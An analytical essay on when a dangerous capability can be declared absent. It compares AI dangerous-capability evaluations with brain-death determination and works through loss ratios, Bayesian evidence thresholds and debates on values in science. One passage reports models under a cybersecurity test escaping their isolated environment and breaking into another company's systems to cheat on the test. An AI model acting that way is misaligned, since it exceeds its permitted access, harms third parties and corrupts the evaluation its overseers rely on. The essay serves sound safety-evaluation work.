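# Declaring Dangerous AI Capabilities Absent: Unequal Error Costs and the Comparison with Brain Death

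## What it means to declare a brain function or an AI capability absent

Brain death is death that doctors establish by examining the brain of a patient whose heart still beats because a ventilator does the breathing. They declare the patient dead if they find no sign that the brain works, under conditions where a working brain would have shown one. Companies that build large AI models reason similarly before they release a new one. They test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If they find no such ability, they may conclude that the model lacks it.

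Doctors declare a brain function absent, and evaluators declare an AI capability absent, after tests fail to find it. One clear positive result proves that the function or capability is present, but a negative result has several possible explanations. In a brain examination, for example, the function may be gone, a drug may be masking it, or the examiner may have used too weak a stimulus. Further negative results reduce the doubt but don't remove it.

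According to *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (Greer, Shemie and colleagues, 2020), the consensus statement of an international panel called the World Brain Death Project, every reflex on a list must be absent before a doctor declares brain death, and a single contrary sign is enough to stop the declaration. Any eye movement when the doctor runs ice water into the ear is incompatible with brain death, and so is one spontaneous breath during the breathing test. But *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) cites a survey of physicians at academic medical centers in which 28.3 percent reported ordering a further test to confirm death after the patient had breathed, even though the breath had already shown that the patient was alive.

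A success has to be clear, though. A limb can jerk because of a reflex in the spinal cord, and it takes experience to distinguish that from a movement involving the brain. AI evaluators face ambiguous successes too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in was excellent evidence of a dangerous skill, even though a good score on the test would have been poor evidence of the skills its tasks measured.

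### Brain death in law and at the bedside

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors needed only a stopped heart and stopped breathing to declare death. Ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart and lungs working after the brain had failed. Two French neurologists described such patients in 1959, and a Harvard committee published the first clinical criteria for brain death in 1968 (Spears, Mian and Greer, 2022, *Brain death*). Every US state has since adopted some form of a model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person with "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem", which controls breathing and basic reflexes, is dead.

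A patient declared brain-dead is legally dead, not just expected to die. After the declaration, doctors may remove the ventilator or, with the necessary consent, recover organs. The patient also counts as dead for inheritance, insurance and marriage. Fitzsimmons and colleagues quote an estimate that about 2 percent of hospital deaths are brain deaths.

Greer and colleagues define brain death as complete and permanent loss of brain function. Three findings establish it: a coma from which nothing rouses the patient, the absence of brainstem reflexes, and the inability to breathe independently. In the American Academy of Neurology's *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death* (2023), David Greer, who also led the most recent US guideline, described brain death as the result of a search: "clinicians cannot observe or elicit any clinical signs of brain function".

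What absence means also depends on what doctors are looking for. Greer and colleagues distinguish brain function, which a doctor can observe at the bedside, from brain activity, which instruments can record in cells. Under their guideline, doctors may declare a patient dead even if some cells still work and parts of the brain still regulate hormones. Fitzsimmons and colleagues object that the statute requires the loss of *all* functions. Estimates of how many patients declared brain dead retain some function of the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hormones and the body's water balance, range from 9 to 90 percent. Doctors wrongly declare all of these patients dead under the critics' reading of the law, but make no error under the guideline's. Better tests would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which functions must be gone.

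The examination comes late in the process. Under the World Brain Death Project's rules, doctors must first know what injured the brain, and the injury must be severe enough to explain the loss of all its functions. They then rule out conditions that imitate brain death. Core temperature should be at least 36 °C, and systolic blood pressure at least 100 mmHg in an adult. Sedatives must also have time to clear, and one rule is to wait five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to eliminate half of a drug). An observation period follows, which lasts at least 24 hours if a cardiac arrest caused the injury.

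Only then does the doctor test for arousal with sound and painful pressure, shine a light into the pupils, touch the corneas, and stimulate the throat and windpipe to provoke a gag or a cough. The last step is the apnea test, which lets carbon dioxide build up in the blood to see whether the patient tries to breathe. If the doctor cannot complete part of the examination or remove a confounding condition, an ancillary test has to support the diagnosis, usually a scan of blood flow in the brain or, in some countries, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. If all the findings are consistent with brain death, the doctor declares death.

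A case in Spears and colleagues shows why the order matters. A patient arrived comatose after more than half an hour of resuscitation, with fixed pupils and no brainstem reflexes, and had received no sedatives. The examination looked like brain death, but the first scan did not show enough swelling to explain the findings, so the doctors waited. About 36 hours later, a second scan showed massive swelling that had forced brain tissue out of place, and the doctors then declared brain death.

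### One examination or several

In the United States, the current guideline for determining brain death, which the American Academy of Neurology issued with three other medical societies in 2023, requires one examination of an adult, including the apnea test, and says doctors "may" perform a second. For children, it requires two examinations and two apnea tests, 12 hours apart. Doctors need ancillary tests, such as scans, only in particular circumstances. *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* (Suthar, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2024) lists these: an examination or apnea test that doctors cannot complete, an unclear result, or a metabolic disturbance that they cannot correct.

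The guideline's authority comes from agreement among experts. According to MDedge's *New guidelines for determining brain death released*, a panel of 20 voted anonymously, in three rounds, on each of 85 recommendations. Each recommendation's level depends on how far the panel agreed. Level A means that doctors "must" follow it, level B that they "should", and level C that they "may". The panel chose this method because high-quality evidence was lacking, so a level A rating does not imply that a large study supports the rule. The World Brain Death Project also had weak evidence, and said it issued strong recommendations to prevent premature or mistaken declarations of death. A teaching guide from May 2026, *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* by Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues, still builds on the 2023 guideline.

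Elsewhere the rules differ a good deal. *Variability in brain death determination in Europe* (2014) reports that half of 28 European countries in a survey required additional tests. The number of examinations ranged from one to three, and the minimum interval between them from nothing to 12 hours. Worldwide, *Determination of death by neurologic criteria around the world* (Lewis, Bakkar and colleagues, 2020) found that 22 of 78 distinct national protocols, or 28 percent, always required an ancillary test. Brazil requires two examinations, an apnea test and at least one ancillary test (*The role of neuroimaging in the determination of brain death*). In India, a board of four doctors certifies two sets of tests, six hours apart for adults (Mehta, 2026, *Centre Asks States To Ensure Uniform Brain Stem Death Certification Guidelines*). In Britain, where the legal concept is death of the brain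 stem, doctors also test twice, and the time of death under the 2025 code is the end of the second set of tests, according to *New Testing Form* (Gardiner, 2024).

Countries disagree even on which extra tests are acceptable. Austria requires a recording of the brain's electrical activity in every case and forbids catheter angiography, an X-ray study of the brain's arteries, according to *Computed Tomography Angiography (CTA) in Selected Scenarios*. The US guideline no longer accepts the electrical recording as an ancillary test, and the World Brain Death Project treats catheter angiography as the reference standard. This disagreement suggests that medicine has no single established procedure for AI developers to copy.

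### How developers evaluate a capability

In AI development, the counterpart to the legal definition is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to produce a biological weapon. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write their own thresholds and publish them in safety frameworks.

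A dangerous-capability evaluation consists of the tests and reasoning a developer uses to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The tests may be exam questions on laboratory technique, simulated networks for the model to attack, or trials in which some volunteers get the model's help with a task and others do not. No score is enough to decide the question by itself, so specialists weigh the results, often with advice from outside testers, and the company's leadership decides. The company reports the outcome in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, known risks and safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, or if the developer cannot rule that out, the developer should apply stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, closer monitoring of users, limits on who gets access, and tighter security against theft of the model.

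A dangerous AI capability is harder to specify than a reflex. A pupil either reacts to light or does not, regardless of who tests it, but whether an AI capability is dangerous depends on who uses it. CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. The primer describes the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor as a gate, and the actor's existing expertise, money, materials and equipment as a ladder to which a model adds rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds very little for someone without centrifuges, while help with arranging centrifuges could matter to a state that owns them. A finding of absence for the first actor is therefore almost no evidence of absence for the second.

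### The two errors and their names

Doctors and developers can each be wrong in two ways. In the table and everywhere below, "negative" and "positive" refer to the brain function or the AI capability.

| Error | Brain death | AI evaluation | Usual name in medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative: a finding of absence when the function or capability is present | Doctors declare a living patient dead, and may withdraw support or recover organs | A developer releases a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards | False positive |
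| False positive: a finding or assumption of presence when the function or capability is absent | Doctors continue to support a dead patient; the family waits and organs may be lost | A developer delays or restricts a model that lacks the capability | False negative |

The last column can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. Medical authors treat death as the condition that the tests detect, so they call a mistaken declaration of death a false positive. Lewis, Kirschen and Badenes (2023), for instance, write in *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria* that public trust depends on preventing "false positive determinations", which the table calls false negatives. Similarly, an apnea test is "positive" if the patient did not breathe.

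Sensitivity and specificity change places as well. In a medical paper, the sensitivity of a brain-death test is the share of dead patients whom it identifies as dead, and its specificity is the share of living patients whom it identifies as living. Counted relative to function:

- sensitivity for function = medical specificity = 1 − false negative rate
- specificity for function = medical sensitivity = 1 − false positive rate

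*Ancillary tests for brain death* (Duvuru, Sanker and colleagues, 2025) gives transcranial Doppler, an ultrasound test of blood flow in the brain, a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean the test would fail to indicate death in 10 of every 100 patients who are dead and would wrongly indicate it in 2 of every 100 who are alive. Confusing the two figures can be a serious mistake. For radionuclide angiography, which follows a radioactive tracer into the head, Greer and colleagues list a sensitivity of 98.5 percent and a specificity of 56 percent. Someone who took the higher figure as the test's ability to find remaining function would think it excellent, but a specificity of 56 percent means it would wrongly indicate death in 44 of every 100 living patients.

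Specificity in the medical sense is also the less well measured of the two. Greer and colleagues list it as 100 percent for several scans, including catheter angiography, but say they assumed this value from experimental data because the studies reported only on patients already confirmed as brain dead. Such studies can measure how often a scan agrees with a correct declaration, but not how often it would support a wrong one.

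Wrong declarations are hard to count for another reason. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, the American Academy of Neurology maintained until 2023 that no patient had recovered neurological function after a declaration under its criteria; that year it conceded two cases. Critics call the earlier record self-fulfilling, since doctors usually withdraw support soon after the declaration, and a patient who could have recovered function then has no chance to. A released AI model stays in use, so a capability that its developer missed has many more chances to be discovered, although that may happen only when it causes harm.

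### Four claims that sound alike

"The model does not have this capability" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim is "it did not do it in our tests", and its worth depends entirely on the tests. CSIS points out that a model's performance varies with the prompts, the tools, the time available, the user's expertise and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. Similarly, a medical chart could accurately mark every reflex absent and still not justify a declaration of brain death, because it leaves out the patient's temperature and recent drugs.

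The claim "It does it in fewer than one attempt in N" puts an upper limit on how often a capability appears. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, at 95 percent confidence. A model with exactly that rate would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one harmful output in the next 520 prompts. For a malicious user with time to keep trying, a capability that appears once in 174 attempts is present. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. The bedside examination for brain death has no close parallel, because it is not designed to estimate how often a reflex appears in one patient. The error rates doctors deal with are rates across patients.

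A much stronger statement is that the model cannot do the task with the resources an adversary has. This covers attempts that nobody has made yet, by people who may have better tools than the testers, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the adversary. The definition of brain death has a similar clause about resources. Greer and colleagues call a loss of function permanent if it cannot return on its own and "will not be restored through intervention". Fitzsimmons and colleagues object that this replaces a fact about the patient, whether anyone *could* reverse the condition, with a decision by doctors about what they will attempt. A developer that assumes a poorly equipped attacker makes a similar choice, and its finding may not hold if real attackers are better equipped.

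Finally, "presence is not established" describes the state of the evidence and is compatible with presence. Two studies in the CSIS primer show how easily it can be mistaken for a stronger claim. In one, non-experts with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 did not significantly change how many completed several stages of it. The second study did not establish an effect. Concluding that the models could not help in the laboratory would also require knowing how large an effect the trial could have missed, and even then the conclusion would apply to models that are now more than a year old.

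A developer can rule out a capability when it has enough evidence to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Failing to rule it out does not show that the model has it. Medicine has a settled way of handling inconclusive evidence of this kind. If a patient takes no breath during an apnea test but their carbon dioxide has not risen far enough, doctors repeat the test or use an ancillary one, and the patient is legally alive in the meantime.

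### Capability and willingness

All four claims become harder to interpret when a model can do something but refuses to. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a test that counts harmful outputs measures refusal and ability together. A model might produce no harmful outputs in 520 prompts because it knows nothing useful about the subject, or because it is an expert that refuses reliably. Only ignorance would justify a finding that the capability is absent, because refusal is a safeguard that users may find ways around.

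CSIS distinguishes dangerous capability, which concerns what a model enables someone to do, from misalignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that follows instructions can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, and a misaligned model may be too weak to do much harm.

Doctors largely avoid this problem because they test reflexes and the drive to breathe, neither of which requires the patient to understand a request or agree to it. Evaluators usually have to ask a model to perform a task. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse, to learn what the model could do. They still need to test the released version to learn how often it will do it.

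## How the costs of the two errors set the standard of proof

Negative results never remove all doubt, so doctors and developers have to decide how much doubt to accept. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to work this out based on how harmful each of the two errors would be.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, given all the evidence so far. If the developer acts as if the capability is absent, it makes a false negative with probability p. If it acts as if the capability is present, it makes a false positive with probability 1 − p. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the error gives the expected cost of each choice. The developer should act as if the capability is absent only when that choice has no higher an expected cost than the other:

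p × (cost of a false negative) ≤ (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive)

Dividing both sides by the cost of a false positive leaves a single number to estimate, the loss ratio L:

p × L ≤ 1 − p

Solving for p gives the highest tolerable probability that the capability is present:

p ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and the limit is 50 percent, so the developer should go with the likelier answer. At L = 10 the limit is about 9 percent, at L = 100 it is just under 1 percent, and at L = 1,000 it is about 0.1 percent. A developer that considers a missed capability a hundred times as bad as a needless delay should therefore treat the model as dangerous until it is more than 99 percent sure that the model is not.

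The developer only has to say how many needless delays it would accept to avoid one missed capability, so it doesn't have to put a monetary value on an epidemic. It has to measure the cost of each error as the difference between the wrong choice and the right one. If stronger safeguards would have prevented only half of the harm a dangerous model does, only that half counts toward the cost of a false negative.

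Legal scholars derive the standard of proof in criminal trials in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90 percent. The entry adds that the ratio of false convictions to false acquittals depends on how strong the evidence is across all the cases that come to trial, so a 90 percent threshold need not produce one false conviction for every nine false acquittals. Similarly, a developer with L = 100 should not expect one missed capability per hundred needless delays. If its probabilities are accurate, it can expect at most about 1 percent of the models it clears to have the capability.

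### How strong the evidence has to be

The rule applies to the probability after testing. To find out how strong the tests have to be, the developer needs to separate what it believed beforehand from what the tests added. This is easier with odds, meaning the probability of presence divided by the probability of absence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

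odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

For a clean result, in which the tests find nothing, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. A ratio of 1 means that the result is worthless as evidence, and a ratio near 0 means that it is strong evidence of absence. Since the tolerable odds after the test are 1/L, the requirement is:

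likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives this rule for AI evaluations and gives the example of a regulator who sets L at 100, starts from even odds, and therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at most 0.01. The table adds a lower prior and a lower loss ratio. Its percentages show what share of capable models the tests would have to catch, assuming they never raise a false alarm.

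| Probability of presence before testing | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (odds of 1) | 0.1 (catch 90 percent) | 0.01 (catch 99 percent) |
| 10 percent (odds of 1/9) | 0.9 (catch 10 percent) | 0.09 (catch 91 percent) |

Almost any clean test is enough when the prior probability of danger is low and the loss ratio L is modest, but the tests have to be nearly perfect when the prior odds are even and L = 100. The number of clean trials this takes depends on how often a dangerous model would show the behavior being tested, and it can reach tens of thousands if the behavior is rare.

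The same reasoning applies to the accuracy figures for brain-death scans. The ultrasound test discussed above indicates death in 90 percent of dead patients and, wrongly, in 2 percent of living ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022. Starting from even odds, that justifies a declaration only if L is 45 or less. If the bedside examination had already reduced the probability of remaining function to 10 percent, the same scan would justify a declaration for an L of up to about 400, provided that the scan and the examination do not tend to fail in the same patients. The tracer scan that wrongly indicates death in 44 percent of living patients has a ratio of about 0.45, which from even odds justifies a declaration only if L is about 2 or less.

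Researchers who measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks have begun to adjust their statistics to reflect that one error is worse than the other. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least 95 percent power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. As an example of such an effect, they suggest a model that makes people five times as good at the task. They also want lenient corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, since strict corrections can hide real risks. Researchers who find no significant effect would have to show statistically that any effect lies within limits they set in advance.

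This is a clear improvement on common practice, but less strict than it sounds. A study with 95 percent power and a 5 percent false alarm rate gives a clean result a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. That is enough for an L of 19 if the starting odds are even. A study with 80 percent power, a common target in other research, is enough only for an L of less than 5. A single study would need about 99 percent power to justify an L of 100 from even odds.

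### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades, mostly to decide whether to treat a disease they are not sure a patient has. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, asked how probable a disease has to be before treatment is better than no treatment. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their answer. They assigned a value to each of the four possible outcomes: treating a sick patient, treating a healthy one, leaving a sick patient untreated and leaving a healthy one untreated. The benefit of treatment is the difference it makes to a sick patient, and its harm is the difference it makes to a healthy one. Doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above:

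harm / (harm + benefit)

This is the same formula as 1/(1 + L), where L is the benefit divided by the harm. A cheap and safe drug for a deadly infection has a high L, so doctors should give it even when the infection is unlikely. In the comparison with brain death, remaining brain function corresponds to the disease, and continued life support to the treatment.

The classic threshold model assumes that the probability of disease and the values of the outcomes are independent, and *The threshold model revisited* also considers what happens if they are not. AI developers probably face the second case, because a more capable AI model is both more likely to have a dangerous skill and more expensive to delay. A developer therefore can't safely reuse the loss ratio from an earlier model.

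Medical researchers still use the formula. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to software that helps decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers or leave it. The study specifies seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, instead of defending one, and reports how its policies perform under them. AI developers could do the same with L. If a finding of absence holds at every ratio between 10 and 1,000, nobody needs to determine which ratio in that range is right.

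### When further testing beats both verdicts

Doctors and developers usually have a third option, which is to run another test before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer added this option to their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) by replacing the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, doctors should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper one, they should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only if the probability lies between the two.

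The two limits follow from comparing expected costs. Take the cost of a false positive as the unit. Let m be the share of capable models that the test misses, f the share of incapable models that it wrongly flags, and c the cost of the test, including any delay. The expected costs are:

- acting as if the capability is absent: p × L
- acting as if the capability is present: 1 − p
- testing and then following the result: (p × m × L) + ((1 − p) × f) + c

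Suppose L is 100, and a test misses 5 percent of capable models, wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, and costs a twentieth as much as a needless delay. If the probability that the capability is present is 5 percent, the expected cost is 5 for acting as if it is absent, 0.95 for assuming it is present, and about 0.40 for testing, so testing is the best choice.

Testing remains the best choice as long as the probability of presence is between:

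(f + c) / ((1 − m) × L + f) and (1 − f − c) / (1 − f + m × L)

With these numbers, the limits are about 0.16 percent and 14 percent. Below the lower limit, the test would find too few capable models to justify its cost. Above the upper limit, the developer should apply the safeguards straight away, because a clean result would be too rare or leave too much doubt to justify the cost of testing. According to the tuberculosis paper *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, doctors can derive both limits from the original treatment threshold and the test's likelihood ratios.

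The upper limit depends heavily on the miss rate, because the formula multiplies that rate by L. If the test missed 1 percent of capable models instead of 5, testing would be worthwhile up to a probability of about 45 percent. A developer with a high loss ratio therefore gains more from a test that rarely misses than from one that rarely raises false alarms.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes, and suggests beginning with simple methods such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails at simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at the real ones, so failure may be enough to rule out elevated risk, provided the model was trying. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, since many harmless models can also answer the questions. An easy test therefore misses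 few dangerous models but flags many harmless ones, which is sensible when a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

### Whose judgment sets the standard

None of these formulas determines what L should be. Comparing a possible epidemic with a delayed product, or a living patient's death with the loss of organs for transplant, requires a moral judgment. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make such judgments, and their arguments apply directly to people who test AI models.

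In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments as scientists. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out the argument. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. No hypothesis is ever completely certain, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. One of Rudner's examples was the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, which we would want to be very sure of before accepting.

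In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, so a single decision to accept the batch as safe can't suit both the veterinarian and the doctor. Using the strictest standard for everyone would not solve the problem, because that standard would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let others decide whether to use the vaccine.

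Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 percent, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either. But he admitted that his view faced serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

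Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, suggested a different way out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarizes. On his view, scientists commit to shared standards of inference when they join the profession, and can then apply them without making a moral judgment in each case. Diagnosing brain death fits this description fairly well. A neurologist follows an expert panel's guideline rather than choosing a loss ratio for each patient, though the panel still had to judge how much caution was enough. AI developers have much less of a shared standard to follow, because each writes its own thresholds.

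Douglas, who later defended Rudner, argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that value judgments enter well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic industrial chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks overstating dioxin's danger, which leads to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks understating it. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s that found less cancer helped to weaken water standards in Maine. The raw data that Jeffrey's scientists would use to calculate a probability therefore already reflect a choice about which error is worse.

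Douglas thinks that values can help determine how much evidence a claim needs, but they can't take the place of evidence. Neither a developer's wish to release a model nor fear of a catastrophe is evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

### Evaluators who report and companies that decide

AI evaluation often follows Jeffrey's division of labor, in which testers report their findings and company leaders decide what to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations to make high-stakes decisions about releasing models.

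Jeffrey's advice is useful here because the same finding can support several decisions with different stakes. Suppose that testers put the probability of a dangerous capability at 2 percent. A company might reasonably release the model through a service that it monitors and can shut down, if it estimates L at 20 and so tolerates up to about 5 percent. It should not publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone could use to run it without safeguards, if it estimates L at 1,000 for that decision and so tolerates only about 0.1 percent. If the testers reported only "below the threshold," readers could not tell that the finding supports the first decision but not the second.

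But evaluators also make many choices like those about the rat livers. They must decide whether a laboratory protocol with one serious mistake counts as dangerous help, and whether a cyberattack that succeeded after a hint counts as a success. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out, a scorer who flags borderline answers will measure a higher rate of harm from the same model. The company's leaders may never learn that someone made this choice. Douglas's argument is convincing here, and evaluators could respond by scoring doubtful cases both ways and reporting both results.

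Advisers also have to put their results in a form that their audience can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion on this practical ground, arguing that advisers have to make value judgments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues similarly that the UN's climate panel, which some philosophers regard as a model of neutral reporting, still has to translate its findings. An evaluator who has to say yes or no when asked whether a model has reached a threshold is in the same position, since either answer includes a view about how much doubt is acceptable.

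Audi distinguishes accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, and notes that a scientist might accept that a drug is safe while opposing its general use. An evaluator can likewise believe that a model lacks a capability and still recommend stronger safeguards. Doctors can't separate the two when they declare brain death, because the declaration is both a finding and a legal act, and the law doesn't allow a patient to be dead for the purpose of organ recovery and alive for the purpose of inheritance. The standard of proof for brain death therefore has to be strict enough for the most serious use, though Jeffrey would object that this makes it too strict for other uses.

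### When nobody can defend a prior

The calculation needs a probability, set before testing, that the function or capability is present, and it is often unclear how to choose one. Doctors have some guidance because they must first establish that the patient has a brain injury severe enough to explain the loss of function. For a new AI model, one competent evaluator might start from 1 percent and another from 50 percent, and the same test results could then lead them to opposite decisions.

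One response is to avoid priors. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If L is above 1 and the only options are to assume absence or presence, minimax requires assuming presence whatever the evidence. Test results can matter if the developer applies minimax to policies, such as "follow the test result". With L = 100 and a test that misses 5 percent of capable models, that policy has an expected cost of 5 if the capability is present. Always assuming presence never costs more than 1, so the developer would choose that policy. The developer could rely on the test only if it missed no more than 1 percent of capable models. Jeffrey called the rule an unprofitable extreme of caution when applied generally, because it amounts to assuming that nature is out to get us. He accepted that it could be right in some circumstances,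 but said that nobody had explained which.

A more useful reply is to ask how high the prior could be before the evidence became insufficient. If a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 and L is 100, the result is sufficient when the prior probability is below about 17 percent. People who disagree about whether the prior is 2 percent or 8 percent can then agree on the decision, and someone who thinks it is 40 percent can see that the dispute is over whether it is below 17 percent. This works only if evaluators publish the likelihood ratio along with the L and the prior they used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* includes all three in its reporting template.

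### When the costs fall on different people

The formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A company bears most of the cost of delaying its own model, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. Suppose a missed capability would do society 100 times as much harm as a delay, but the company would bear only a twentieth of that harm. If the company considers only its own losses, its loss ratio is 5, and it will tolerate a 17 percent chance that the capability is present, while society as a whole should tolerate about 1 percent. The company could report its test results honestly and still release models that are far too risky for everyone else.

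*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) raises a related objection to current safety frameworks. The developer chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, so it decides for society which risks are tolerable. A regulator could set L instead, or the law could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Either would help, but a regulator would still depend on probabilities largely from the developer's own tests.

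The problem is more troubling with brain death. One donor's organs might save four people who will all die if doctors wait for more evidence. If every life counts equally and nothing else matters, wrongly declaring the donor dead would kill one person and waiting would let four die. L is then 1/4, and the formula would allow doctors to declare death with up to an 80 percent chance that the donor was still alive, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

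Defenders of the formula can reply that the inputs are wrong. Killing a patient may be much worse than failing to save one, just as many people think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. A hospital that made such trades would also soon lose the public's trust. Critics can answer that patients have a right not to be used in this way, and that no number of recipients should outweigh it. On that view, the benefit to recipients should be left out of the calculation that sets the standard for declaring death. The critics' position seems easier to defend, because even with corrected inputs the formula would permit the trade if there were enough recipients.

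### When the loss has no limit

As L grows, the tolerable probability of presence approaches zero. If a missed capability could lead to human extinction, and extinction is infinitely bad, any probability of presence above zero gives an infinite expected loss. No finite amount of testing could then justify a finding of absence, and a one in a billion risk would be as unacceptable as a 50 percent risk. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

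Assigning an infinite cost to catastrophe also undermines the case for caution, because withholding a model might itself carry a tiny chance of catastrophe. For example, the model might have helped to find a fatal flaw in critical software before an attacker did. Both choices would then have infinite expected costs, and comparing them would be meaningless. The formula therefore requires a finite L, however large. Doctors already choose one implicitly. A doctor willing to declare death despite a one in 10,000 chance of remaining function treats a wrong declaration as at most 9,999 times as bad as needless support.

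Even a finite L can be too large for any test to satisfy. Suppose an evaluation has a one in 1,000 chance of a basic flaw that would let even a capable model pass it. Repeating the evaluation would not remove the flaw, so the likelihood ratio could never fall below about 0.001. Starting from even odds, a clean result could not justify declaring the capability absent if L were above about 1,000.

Other kinds of evidence can sometimes support stronger conclusions. Douglas recounts that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, several physicists realized that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe investigated and concluded that the probability was infinitesimally small. He relied on an understanding of the physics, and nobody yet understands large AI models that well.

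If such evidence isn't available, the developer can try to reduce the harm a missed capability would do, rather than the doubt about whether one exists. Suppose L is 1,000 and monitoring every released model would prevent 90 percent of that harm. L would fall to 100, and the tolerable probability would rise from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, a standard that good tests have some chance of meeting.

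## How much a series of failed attempts can prove

Suppose a developer asks a model 520 times to do something dangerous, and it fails every time. Its success rate could still be above zero, because a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts would also fail 520 times in a row more often than not. The developer therefore needs to work out which success rates the failures rule out.

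### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model succeeds at any one attempt, and assume for now that the attempts are independent. The model fails once with probability 1 − p, and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

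For 520 attempts, this gives the bound of 0.57 percent mentioned earlier.

There is a shortcut for doing this without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

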